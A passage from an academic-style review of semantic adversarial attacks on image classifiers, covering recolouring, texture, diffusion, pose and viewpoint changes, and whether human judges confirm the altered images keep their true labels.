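Hosseini and Poovendran tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It reduced the accuracy of the VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist pixel attacks fell from 87.3% to 8.4%. These figures are based on the worst of up to 1,000 recolourings of each picture. The first try, which changes only the hue, fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of the pictures. A random change of hue therefore usually did not change the network's answer, although some recolouring did for nearly every picture. Training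 on colour-shifted pictures raised accuracy under attack to 69.1%.

Hosseini and Poovendran judged by eye that the original objects were still recognisable. They appeal to "shape bias", the human tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. Their judgement is plausible for CIFAR-10, since none of its ten classes depends on colour. But keeping the value fixed doesn't fully protect the shape. Pure yellow looks much brighter than pure blue, although they have the same value, so a hue shift can strengthen or weaken an outline.

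They openly accept the consequence that a misclassified clean image is an adversarial example with zero perturbation. This does no harm in a study of what a classifier has failed to learn.

Counting images the classifier already got wrong as adversarial examples overstates the attack's effect. VGG16 misclassified 6.4% of the test images before recolouring and 94.3% under attack, so the attack accounts for about 88 percentage points. Fazlija and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition covers only images whose originals the classifier got right.

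### Recolouring some regions and borrowing texture

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, wanted to recolour ImageNet photographs in ways that look natural. When they tried Hosseini and Poovendran's method on ImageNet, it produced a chosen wrong answer only 1.2% of the time.

The colour attack cAdv uses a network that adds colour to black-and-white photographs. The network takes in the lightness of each pixel and "hints", which are spots of colour at particular places. The attack adjusts the colours and positions of the hints until the classifier gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Because the network has learned to spread colour smoothly within an object's edges, the result has patches of new colour and no speckle.

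To decide which regions to recolour, cAdv sorts the pixels into eight groups by colour and measures how uncertain the network's colour predictions are for each group. Roads are nearly always grey, so the network's predictions for them are confident, but an umbrella could be any colour. The attack takes 50 hints from the true colours of the most predictable groups (usually four). These hints keep the predictable regions close to their original colours, while the attack can freely recolour the others.

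The other attack, tAdv, changes texture. Inside an image network, feature maps record where patterns such as stripes or bumps occur. The correlations between these maps, added up over all positions, describe the texture of a picture without its layout. tAdv alters the photograph to minimise

$$\alpha L_{\text{texture}} + \beta J.$$

The term $L_{\text{texture}}$ falls as the photograph's correlations approach those of a second photograph, taken from the target class. $J$ falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target class, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. To make a classifier label a lighthouse as a nautilus, for example, tAdv uses the texture of the nautilus photograph that most resembles the lighthouse in a network's features. The standard setting stops after 14 small steps because a longer run can make the photograph look like a painting.

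With full access to the classifier, cAdv made three networks give the chosen wrong answer for 99.8% to 100% of pictures, and tAdv did so for 98.0% to 99.7%. Pictures made with cAdv against ResNet-50 also fooled the other two networks, which the attack had not used, 29% and 31% of the time, compared with 17% and 13% for a standard pixel attack.

### Which picture looks real?

Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 paid workers pairs of pictures, one attacked and one unaltered, and asked which was realistic. Each pair appeared for three seconds, and at least ten workers judged it. If people couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the attacked picture half the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the most convincing version of cAdv and 43.3% for the most convincing version of tAdv. For a pixel attack allowed to make changes of up to about a third of the brightness range, the figure was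 33.2%.

The results for individual classes cast doubt on the study's design. Workers chose cAdv's pictures of mergansers, a kind of duck, 65% of the time and its pictures of photocopiers 30% of the time. For a pixel attack with very small changes, the figures were 75% and 27%. If each attacked picture had appeared beside its own original, workers should have chosen the pixel attack's pictures about 50% of the time in every class. Workers were probably often comparing different photographs and preferring ducks to photocopiers. The study made 600 pairs from 200 attacked pictures, which fits this explanation. Such preferences add noise and make an unnatural colour harder to detect.

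Fazlija and colleagues showed people pictures one at a time and got a very different result for cAdv. On a scale from −2 to +2, people rated cAdv's pictures −1.67 on average and real photographs +0.92. The researchers attacked a classifier trained to resist pixel changes, which may have required more conspicuous colours.

Neither study collected people's labels for the pictures, so the validated success rates of cAdv and tAdv are unknown. They are probably high for the ten classes that Bhattad and colleagues used, which include umbrellas, golf carts and pretzels, because people don't usually identify these objects by colour.

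### Why classifiers fail where people don't

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose from 16 categories, including cat and elephant. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture.

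When answers matched either the shape or the texture, people matched the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% of the time, and three other networks between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common for both people and networks. All four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures cover the kind of network that Bhattad and colleagues attacked, but not today's classifiers.

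One explanation is the training data. A network that used only 9×9-pixel patches, too small to show an object's shape, still ranked the correct ImageNet label among its top five 70.0% of the time. If small patches of fur or metal are enough to identify most photographs, training does little to make a network learn shapes.

Geirhos and colleagues then redrew all the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so the bias towards texture came largely from the data.

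This helps to explain tAdv. With the adversarial term switched off, borrowed texture still produced the target class for 25% of pictures at the standard weight. The reported figure at twice the weight is 99.6%, but the same figure is given for a run with the adversarial term switched on, so one of them may be a copying error. A person looking at the lighthouse would rely on its outline, which the attack hardly changes.

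Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale objects about as well as coloured ones. Wrong colours can do more harm than missing ones, because they may be evidence for another class. When Bhattad and colleagues ran cAdv without colour hints, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, which is a fish. Attacks aimed at "golf cart" tinted pictures green, like the grass in most golf-cart photographs.

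### When colour or texture decides the label

People's preference for shape also depends on the labels they can choose from. Geirhos and colleagues used 16 categories in their experiment, most of which have distinctive shapes, and merged ImageNet's finer classes into them, so that "tabby cat" became "cat". The same edit can preserve a broad label but not a narrow one. For example, a cat with elephant skin is still a cat but no longer a tabby.

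The table works through some illustrative tasks, judging each picture by how the object looks.

| Task | New colour | New surface texture |
|---|---|---|
| Car or boat? | Same label | Same label |
| Ripe or unripe tomato? | New label if red becomes green | Usually the same label |
| Black swan or white swan? | New label if black becomes white | Same label |
| Horse or zebra? | Same label while the stripes show | New label if the stripes go |
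| Tabby or Siamese cat? | Can change the label | Can change the label |
| Wooden or steel spoon? | Usually the same label | New label |

Tasks in the lower rows need information that shape doesn't provide. Ripe and unripe tomatoes can have the same outline, and so can wooden and steel spoons. A classifier that relies on texture to recognise wood is using the right evidence. If tAdv gives a wooden spoon the surface of a steel one, "steel" may be the correct answer.

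The rule that cAdv uses to choose regions doesn't prevent it from changing colours that matter to the label. cAdv keeps the colours that the network can predict from a black-and-white picture and changes the ones it can't. A tomato in a black-and-white picture could be red or green, so the network will be uncertain and the attack may recolour it. An unpredictable colour carries information that the lightness pattern doesn't. That information is irrelevant to the label of an umbrella, but it may be all that distinguishes a ripe tomato from an unripe one.

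Making a recolouring more natural can make it more likely to change the label. Shifting the hue of a whole photograph of a ripe tomato turns the tomato green, along with everything else that was red, and turns the leaves an odd colour. A viewer may realise that the photograph is tinted and still judge the tomato ripe. If cAdv recolours only the tomato, the picture looks more believable, but the tomato looks unripe. People asked which picture looks real would favour the second edit, even though it changed the label.

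The StyleGAN edits to bedrooms avoided most of these problems because a room's colours rarely affect whether it is a bedroom. The same edits would need a new label check if the classes were "painted wall" and "brick wall".

### Diffusion attacks and their quality scores

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in steps. At each step, the attack alters the unfinished picture to make the classifier more likely to mislabel it. The diffusion model then removes whatever looks like noise, so the remaining changes tend to resemble real textures, edges and background details.

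AdvDiffuser (Chen et al., 2023) uses a mask meant to protect the main object. The mask covers the parts of the photograph that most influenced the classifier's output, and the attack restores those parts after each stage while editing the rest. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses a similar map of influence to carry over content from a reference picture. AdvDiffuser's mask can fail because it is derived from the classifier under attack. If that classifier recognises a golf cart by the grass, the mask will protect the grass and leave the cart open to editing.

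Other diffusion attacks change more than style. Fazlija and colleagues found that one called ACA produced images that only vaguely resembled the originals, and that the main object was often abstract. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) also reports that ACA disrupts the original image's structure.

Researchers usually use automatic scores to support the claim that such pictures look natural or keep their content. A picture could still score well on any of the common measures after its label had changed.

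| Score | What it measures | How it could miss a new label |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Whether a set of pictures has similar statistics to a set of real ones | Every mug becomes a bowl and every bowl a mug |
| LPIPS, SSIM | How similar two pictures look | The label depends on a small detail, such as a handle |
| CLIP score | Whether a network finds similar content in two pictures | The network makes the same mistake as the classifier |
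| NIMA-AVA, CNN-IQA | How attractive or well made one picture is | The mug becomes an attractive bowl |

The 2025 paper on adversary preferences reports that its altered pictures got higher aesthetic scores than the clean ones. The altered pictures may really look better, but the scores are not evidence about what the pictures show.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, show that making an attack more successful can make it worse at preserving content. Their attack needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It reduced average accuracy across eleven classifiers to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs (lower is better). When they also used the diffusion model to move the picture towards the classifier's second most probable class, accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose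 to 67.4.

They acknowledge that this guidance can introduce features of the other class, so some of the additional "errors" might be correct answers about pictures that now show something else. When they used the guidance at a weaker setting without the rest of the attack, ResNet-50 still got 85.2% of the pictures right, which suggests that such cases were uncommon at that setting. They don't report the same test for the stronger setting, which produced the 6.1%. They also offer an alternative that makes small changes to the original text prompt. This raised FID by at most 0.7.

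Readers can also overlook a missing label check when they compare results across papers. AdvDiffuser's main results list its 99.1% success rate on generated faces beside the 91.1% that Song and colleagues based on workers' votes. The main AdvDiffuser paper mentions no such vote for its own figure, so the two numbers may measure different things.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute even for people's judgements of realism. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, a score related to FID ranked a recolouring attack called Natural Color Fool best of six and AdvPP last, while people found AdvPP the most convincing and Natural Color Fool the least. Sample size may explain part of this reversal, because such scores tend to be worse for smaller sets of pictures. Natural Color Fool had fooled the classifier with about 2,700 pictures and AdvPP with only about 240. But even the best of the scores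 for individual pictures agreed only weakly with people, with correlations rarely above 0.3.

Fazlija and colleagues list two papers on diffusion attacks that used human raters, one by Dai and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues, but say that neither adequately measured whether people notice the changes. In their own experiment, ACA changed the classifier's answer for 42.8% of the photographs, but we can't tell from ratings of realism how many of those pictures still showed the original object.

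## Changing the pose of an object or the viewpoint of the camera

Changing a tomato's colour can change its true label from ripe to unripe, but moving only the camera leaves the object's shape, colour and material as they were, so its true label seems certain to stay the same. Turning the object in front of a fixed camera changes the image in much the same way, apart from the lighting and the background.

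Moving a camera changes the viewpoint without changing the scene, and so does rendering a fixed 3D model from a new angle. A generator can't guarantee that the scene stays the same. Editing StyleGAN's early layers changes the viewpoint of a bedroom, but may also add or remove furniture.

### The object's label and the image's label

With viewpoint changes, "the true label" can mean the object's label, which is the class of the thing in front of the camera, or the image's label, which is the class people can recover from the picture alone. In most photographs the two are the same.

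Seen from directly below, a bus looks like a flat metal floor with axles and an exhaust pipe. A mechanic might recognise it, but most people could probably say only that it was some large vehicle. A cup seen from directly below looks like a disc. The objects are still a bus and a cup, even though most people can't name them from the pictures.

Let $R(o, v)$ be the picture of object $o$ from viewpoint $v$. The object's label $y(o)$ doesn't depend on $v$, so moving the camera can't change it. The image's label $h(R(o, v))$ does depend on $v$. Suppose that from one viewpoint, with the handle out of sight, the mug from earlier looks exactly like a certain bowl:

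$$R(\text{mug}, v) = R(\text{bowl}, v), \quad \text{so} \quad F(R(\text{mug}, v)) = F(R(\text{bowl}, v)).$$

Any classifier $F$ gives the same answer for the mug and the bowl, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Better training can't remove this error, because the picture doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

We can therefore fairly score a classifier against the object's label only on views in which people can still name the object. But we can reasonably expect a system that receives several pictures to keep track of what the object is. For example, a car that films a bus from the moment the bus comes into sight has recorded it from several angles.

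### School buses in strange poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 3D models to measure how often a classifier fails on familiar objects in unfamiliar poses. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 most realistic, mostly vehicles and things found in the street. They rendered each object on a plain background and set its pose with six numbers, three for rotation and three for position.

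In ordinary poses, the classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs. Alcorn and colleagues then chose poses at random, allowing any rotation and any position from very close to the camera to far away, as long as the object's centre stayed in the frame. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of these poses, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that networks misclassify 97% of an object's "pose space". Across all 30 objects, the classifier assigned 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

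The 97% depends heavily on which poses are included. In the ordinary pictures the object was 4 to 8 units from the camera, while the random poses covered a depth of 28 units, so many of them must have shown the object as very small. Others probably showed a close-up of one part of it. Alcorn and colleagues write that people can recognise many of the misclassified pictures, but the main paper gives no figure. They also call classifying an object in an arbitrary pose "ill-posed", meaning that it may have no definite right answer. If so, some of the 97% are not mistakes by the standard of the image's label.

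Another of their experiments is better evidence. They started from poses that the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8° of pitch, 9° of roll or 10° of yaw. Moving the object sideways by 2 pixels or changing its apparent size by 5.4% could also be enough. A person who can name a fire engine can nearly always still name it after it has turned by 8°, so most of these changes should preserve the image's label.

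An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong label. The attacker slightly raises and lowers each pose parameter, measures which direction makes the chosen label more probable, and takes a small step that way. For the median pair of object and target label, this method produced the target label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. The targets were labels the classifier had already often given the object by mistake.

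AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other ImageNet classifiers, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so the poses chosen for fooling Inception-v3 were hardly any harder for AlexNet than random ones. Pictures in which nobody could recognise the object would fool other networks just as often.

The result for YOLOv3, a program that finds and labels objects in a scene, is more informative because it has a baseline. YOLOv3 was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5% of those that had fooled Inception-v3.

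Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate fell to 6.7% on those objects but stayed at 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes. The pictures therefore contained enough detail to identify an object the network had been trained on from every side, perhaps by its paintwork. A person seeing one of these objects for the first time wouldn't know those details, so the low error rate doesn't show that people could have named the objects.

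### Tilting and shifting the whole picture

A much milder change is to rotate a finished photograph by a few degrees and slide it a little to one side. This shows the same side of the object as before. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width or height. A pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to a new position $(u', v')$ with

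$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v,$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation and $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ are the shifts. With only three numbers to choose, the attack can simply try a grid of 775 combinations and keep any that causes an error.

| Images | Unchanged | One random change | Worst change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
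| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

The figures are the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. Following the gradient works well for pixel attacks but did worse here than trying ten random changes, because the classifier's loss rises and falls unevenly as the picture turns.

Rotating or shifting a photograph pushes some of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues put each photograph on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off. Classifiers trained on pictures in this format still had an accuracy under attack of only 15.4% on ImageNet and 6.6% on CIFAR-10.

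Engstrom and colleagues collected no labels from people, and relied on the limits on rotation and shift to keep the altered pictures "visually similar" to the originals. This seems safe for photographs, since a dog tilted by 30° is still a dog. The limits also exclude the half turn that makes a 6 into a 9. Engstrom and colleagues still define an adversarial example by its closeness to the original, but they measure closeness by rotation and shift instead of pixel values.

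Closeness in pixel values has little to do with closeness in rotation and position. An MNIST classifier trained to resist pixel attacks was 1.2% accurate on the worst rotations and shifts, compared with 26% for an ordinary classifier. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, combined with a vote over several randomly rotated copies of each test image, raised accuracy under attack to 98% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, but only to 56% on ImageNet.

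### ViewFool and ImageNet-V

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) extend the search for bad viewpoints to real objects. They photograph an object from about 100 positions and train a neural radiance field on the photos. This network learns the colour and density at every point in a space and can then draw the scene from new positions. The attack searches over six numbers $v$ that set the camera's angles and position.

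It looks for a spread of bad viewpoints, because nobody can place a real camera exactly where the program says. If $p(v)$ is a probability distribution over viewpoints, the attack maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(v)}\big[J(F(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p(v)).$$

The first term is the classifier's average loss on pictures $R(v)$ of an object with label $y$. $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to entropy.

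The classifier ResNet-50 misclassified 98% of 100 computer-made objects in the rendering network's images from the centre of this distribution, and 91% in images of the original 3D models from the same viewpoints. It was wrong 54% of the time for random viewpoints within the same limits, and about 19% of the time for ordinary views. Dong and colleagues also used a phone camera to film eight physical objects from around each predicted viewpoint. The classifier got at least 81% of the frames wrong for each of seven objects, and none wrong for the eighth, an orange.

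The researchers limited the camera's range "to make the captured images recognizable by humans". One angle could take any value, another could vary by 30° either way, and the third could range from 20° to 160°. They set these limits themselves and report no test with human judges. They describe the resulting pictures as natural and easy to recognise, although some show objects upside down or from above.

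The same limits applied to every object, but objects become unrecognisable at different angles. A chair is easy to recognise from many sides, but turning a mug can hide its handle. ViewFool found a view of a green apple that ResNet-50 labelled a tennis ball with 97.8% confidence. If that view hid the stalk, some people might have been unsure what the object was.

The attack's loss uses the object's label, so the earlier argument about a perfect classifier also applies here. Against such a classifier, the search could succeed only at viewpoints where people give the wrong name, such as the one from which the mug looks like a bowl. Limiting the search to a fixed range of angles won't exclude these viewpoints.

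Dong and colleagues used the viewpoints they found against ResNet-50 to build ImageNet-V, a test set with 100 pictures of each of the 100 objects. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%. We can't tell from these figures how far the classifiers fall short of people, because nobody has reported a human score on the set. Having people label ten views of each object would take only 1,000 pictures and would turn the error rates into validated success rates.

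The test set has since grown into ImageNet-V+, which has 100,000 pictures of 1,000 synthetic objects, according to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023). In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) explicitly treat a change of viewpoint as an attack, train classifiers on the worst views they can find, and report large gains in robustness. But if the training views include some from which people can't name the object, the classifier also learns to guess the object from those views.

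### How well people recognise unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people. They took 3D models of 51 kinds of object and rotated each at random. For each object, they kept one pose that EfficientNet, a strong classifier, got right and, where there was one, a pose that it got wrong. Adding the upright poses gave 147 pictures, all without backgrounds.

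Participants chose between two labels for each picture, the correct one and a wrong one to which EfficientNet had assigned a high probability. For one picture, the choice was between a stretcher and a matchstick. Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, with flickering noise after each picture. Everyone then saw the same pictures again with no time limit. Five other image classifiers were tested in the same way.

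| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With enough time, people did as well on the unusual poses as on the upright ones, so these rotations rarely removed the information needed to choose the right label, and the classifiers' failures were real mistakes.

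The selection of poses was slightly unfair to the classifiers, since a network had already misclassified almost half of the unusual ones. Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the poses that EfficientNet got right. People identified nearly all of these correctly, while the five classifiers averaged 80%.

People need time to recognise an object in an odd pose. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the classifiers but made different mistakes. With so little time, people seemed to rely on an object's overall structure and could confuse a jellyfish with a lampshade. The classifiers seemed to rely on details, and mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs.

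Anyone who uses human judgement as the standard must therefore decide how long people may look. People might agree on a picture's label after two seconds, roughly how long they took with no time limit, but be unsure of it after a brief flash. I see no reason to limit viewing time when the goal is to establish what a picture shows. Short exposures are useful for other purposes, such as comparing a classifier with the first stage of human vision.

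The two-choice format also makes people look better than they would if they had to name the object unaided. Someone who sees only a long frame with thin legs can still rule out "matchstick". Suppose that viewers either recognise an object or toss a coin. If they recognise a share $k$ of the pictures, their score is

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - k).$$

A score of 69.8% then means viewers recognised about 40% of the pictures, and 98.9% means about 98%. But even with this correction, a picture counts as recognised if the viewer only ruled out the wrong label.

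The choice of objects also made the task easier for people. Ollikka and colleagues left out objects such as balls, which look the same from every angle, and pens, which have no natural upright position. They chose poses at random rather than searching for ones people would fail to recognize, so the nearly perfect score is evidence about typical odd poses, not about the bus seen from below. To find out when an image loses its label, researchers would have to show people the picture alone, ask what it is, and accept "I can't tell" as an answer.

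### Newer models

Alcorn's 97% is a poor guide to how later classifiers perform. Ollikka and colleagues cite an error rate of 14.5% for EfficientNet on randomly rotated objects. EfficientNet was newer, had trained on far more pictures and was tested on different objects, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models from 2024. On the unusual poses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, almost the same as people with unlimited time. GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. Newer models have replaced all three, and since Gemini had already nearly matched people, we shouldn't assume that the newer models still fail this test.

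Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that changes in viewpoint still reduce performance, but mostly in tasks other than naming objects. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for other programs to use. SigLIP2 and TIPS performed much worse at extreme viewpoints. DINOv3 was generally the best, but it ranked near the bottom for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme angles.

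In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), vision-language models judged how far a task had progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the two were shown from different viewpoints, especially the small and medium-sized models. Prompting them to reason step by step helped the weaker models little. It modestly improved stronger models such as GPT-5 when the viewpoints differed, but often made them worse when the viewpoints matched.

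The largest drops are in robotics, where a vision-language-action model turns camera pictures and written instructions into movements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites the LIBERO-Plus evaluation, in which changing the camera reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moves a simulated camera up to 90° either way around the robot. The model GR00T N1.7 succeeded 28.4% of the time at camera positions it had not trained on, and 38.4% with the paper's correction for camera position. *InfiNoVA* (September 2026) still describes sensitivity to camera position as a problem for such models.

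In these tests, a robot can recognise the laptop lid correctly and still reach for the wrong place. Moving the camera doesn't move the lid or the robot's arm, so the correct movement stays the same. But to find that movement from the picture, the model has to infer where the camera is.

### Rare views and chosen views

One could therefore argue that a flipped bus is just a hard or uncommon picture, and that calling it adversarial confuses an attack with a gap in the training data. Photographers seldom take such pictures, so they are rare in training data. Alcorn and colleagues partly take this view, describing odd poses as natural inputs from outside the training distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places their work on the boundary between adversarial robustness and generalisation to unfamiliar data.

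If a view is so hard that people can't name the object, the label is in doubt and the classifier's answer is not a clear mistake. A view that is merely rare doesn't put the label in doubt, because people can still name the object. Its rarity explains the classifier's mistake but doesn't make the answer correct. People in Ollikka's study had no trouble with poses they had probably seldom seen.

Rarity also offers little protection against someone who can choose the view. The pirate who re-films a boxing match decides where to put the camera, and a shoplifter at an automatic checkout with a fixed camera can lay an item on its side. Neither needs special equipment or access to the model's internals. In Engstrom's experiments, the worst of ten random rotations and shifts reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 48%, and ViewFool's physical tests still worked with a hand-held phone that only roughly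 matched the planned position.

Such views also occur without an attacker, as when a bus overturns or a drone takes photographs from above. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 misclassified photographs from the internet and posed their 3D models to match. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier also got the rendered version wrong 98.3% of the time. Under the attacker definition, a picture of an overturned bus is an adversarial example if someone searched for it, but not if it simply comes from a crash site. Under the label definition, it is an adversarial example in both cases, as long as people can see that it is a bus.

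### When viewpoint is the answer

In some tasks, changing the viewpoint changes the true label, even when people can still see the object clearly. In pose estimation, for example, the program outputs an object's orientation relative to the camera, so if a bus turns by 10°, the correct answer changes by 10°. A classifier that labels photographs as upright or tilted should change its answer for some of Engstrom's rotations. A turn of the head should affect the output of a system that checks whether a driver is facing the road, but not the output of a face-recognition system.

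Viewpoint can also be part of the label when the label is a description in words. *Paparazzi* (2023) tests whether models can match pictures to descriptions such as "car from the bottom". In this task, views of the same car from below and from the side need different answers. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, was poor at distinguishing views of one object, but learned basic viewpoint descriptions after further training on a small set of pictures made from 3D models. Training a network to ignore viewpoint, as Ruan and colleagues' method does for object recognition, could remove the information this task needs.

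## Coarse and fine changes in BigGAN images: attack or distribution shift

A picture of an overturned bus can fool a classifier whether it comes from a crash site or from someone who searched for a misleading view. Some researchers prefer to attribute such failures to distribution shift, a difference between a model's training images and the images it is used on. In *Semantic Adversarial Perturbations using Learnt Representations*, Dunn, Melham and Kroening (2020) first presented large changes to generated pictures as adversarial examples. In later versions, they describe their method as a test of safety under distribution shift rather than a security attack. They also find that coarse changes fool classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks more easily than fine ones do.

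### Changing the numbers inside the generator

BigGAN, the generator in the main experiments, takes random numbers and the name of an ImageNet class, such as "palace", and draws a picture of that class. Each of its 18 layers passes a grid of numbers, called activations, to the next. Poursaeed and colleagues had edited StyleGAN's styles and noise. Dunn and colleagues instead add something to the activations themselves:

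$$h_i = g_i(h_{i-1}) + p_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the generator's $i$-th layer, $h_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before it, and $p_i$ is the perturbation. The size of the whole perturbation is the $L_2$ norm of all the $p_i$ concatenated. Setting $p_i$ to zero everywhere except in the first six, middle six or last six layers restricts the attack to one kind of change. As in StyleGAN, early layers control large-scale features, which here are the shape, size, position and orientation of objects. Perturbing the last layers produces something close to ordinary pixel noise.

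For each picture, the program chooses a wrong class at random, such as "throne" for a palace. It then follows the classifier's gradient towards that class while keeping the perturbation under a small limit, and raises the limit after each step until the classifier predicts the chosen class. The researchers measure the size of the perturbation at that point, so they don't have to decide beforehand how large a change is acceptable. Five judges then decide by majority vote whether the picture still shows its original class.

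### Why the unperturbed picture needs a check too

Before perturbing an image, Dunn and colleagues discard it if the classifier already gets it wrong or if most judges don't see the intended class in it. Given the class "palace", BigGAN sometimes generates an image that nobody would call a palace. If the researchers trusted the class label, they might count a sensible classification of this image as an error, and if they checked only whether the perturbed image shows a palace, they would blame the perturbation for a flaw in the original.

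Depending on the experiment, the judges rejected between 24% and 42% of the unperturbed pictures, which left 95 to 161 for each measurement. The 42% was for one of the pixel-robust classifiers. Judges rejected 69 of that classifier's pictures in the experiment on the first six layers but 43 in the experiment on the last six, although the starting pictures were almost the same. This difference shows how unstable such labels can be. The judges seem to have applied a stricter standard in the first-six-layer experiment. That should leave clearer pictures, which ought to be harder to attack, so the stricter standard probably doesn't explain why this classifier did badly on coarse changes.

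The judges saw each perturbed picture beside its original, which may have helped them recognise the object. They could also answer that a picture was unclear or showed nothing meaningful. An intermediate draft used a single labeller, who didn't know the study's purpose, to avoid differences between labellers.

The first version of the paper shows why a label check matters most for early layers. With a generator that could draw all ten MNIST digits, even small early changes sometimes turned one digit into another, which the researchers called "class smudging". They switched to a generator that drew only 9s, and 77% to 84% of attacks using it kept the label and fooled the certified digit classifier that Song and colleagues had also attacked. This supports the suspicion that using a generator limited to bedrooms helped Poursaeed and colleagues preserve their labels. BigGAN can draw a thousand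 classes, so it doesn't protect labels in this way.

The group also perturbed portraits, each until a classifier predicted ten attributes at once, including baldness, blond hair and glasses. They used no independent judges for this test, and concluded from their own inspection that most faces had kept their original labels. If a face really gained glasses, the classifier would be correct to predict them.

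### Opposite results for coarse and fine changes

Dunn and colleagues tested two standard ImageNet classifiers and two that other researchers had trained to resist pixel attacks. The table gives the mean size of the perturbation needed to fool a classifier, so a higher number means a more robust one.

| Classifiers | First six layers (coarse) | Last six layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|
| Two pixel-robust | 33 and 29 | 141 and 102 |
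| Two standard | 97 and 89 | 24 and 7.4 |

The pixel-robust classifiers withstood fine changes at least four times as large as the standard classifiers did, and coarse changes only about a third as large. Pixel training evidently worked as intended, but it came with a weakness to coarse changes that a pixel attack would never reveal.

We can compare these numbers down a column but not across a row. In the first version, the researchers noticed that a perturbation of a given size could be almost invisible at some layers and obvious at others. Even within a column, two perturbations of equal size can push the picture in different directions and look very different. The table therefore doesn't show that the coarse changes that fooled the robust classifiers would look a third as large to people.

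All four classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and three of them use the ResNet-50 design. The pictures were also all synthetic. The researchers answer that a generated image is equivalent to a real one if the generator has fully learned the training distribution, but this generator clearly hadn't, since its pictures failed the judges' check so often.

On MNIST, training against pixel perturbations barely changed resistance to coarse changes. Dunn and colleagues suggest that coarse and fine features differ little in such small, simple pictures. But Engstrom and colleagues had found that their pixel-robust MNIST classifier did far worse than an ordinary one on rotations and shifts. Perturbing the activations and rotating the image are both coarse changes, yet the same kind of training can affect resistance to them differently.

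### How pixel training could do harm

Dunn and colleagues base their explanation on the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues had measured. Pixel attacks corrupt texture and other fine detail, so training on them teaches the classifier to ignore such detail and rely on large-scale features. These include features that define the object, such as the outline of a palace, and features that merely tend to accompany it, such as an open sky above. Pixel training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds because a small pixel change can't remove either.

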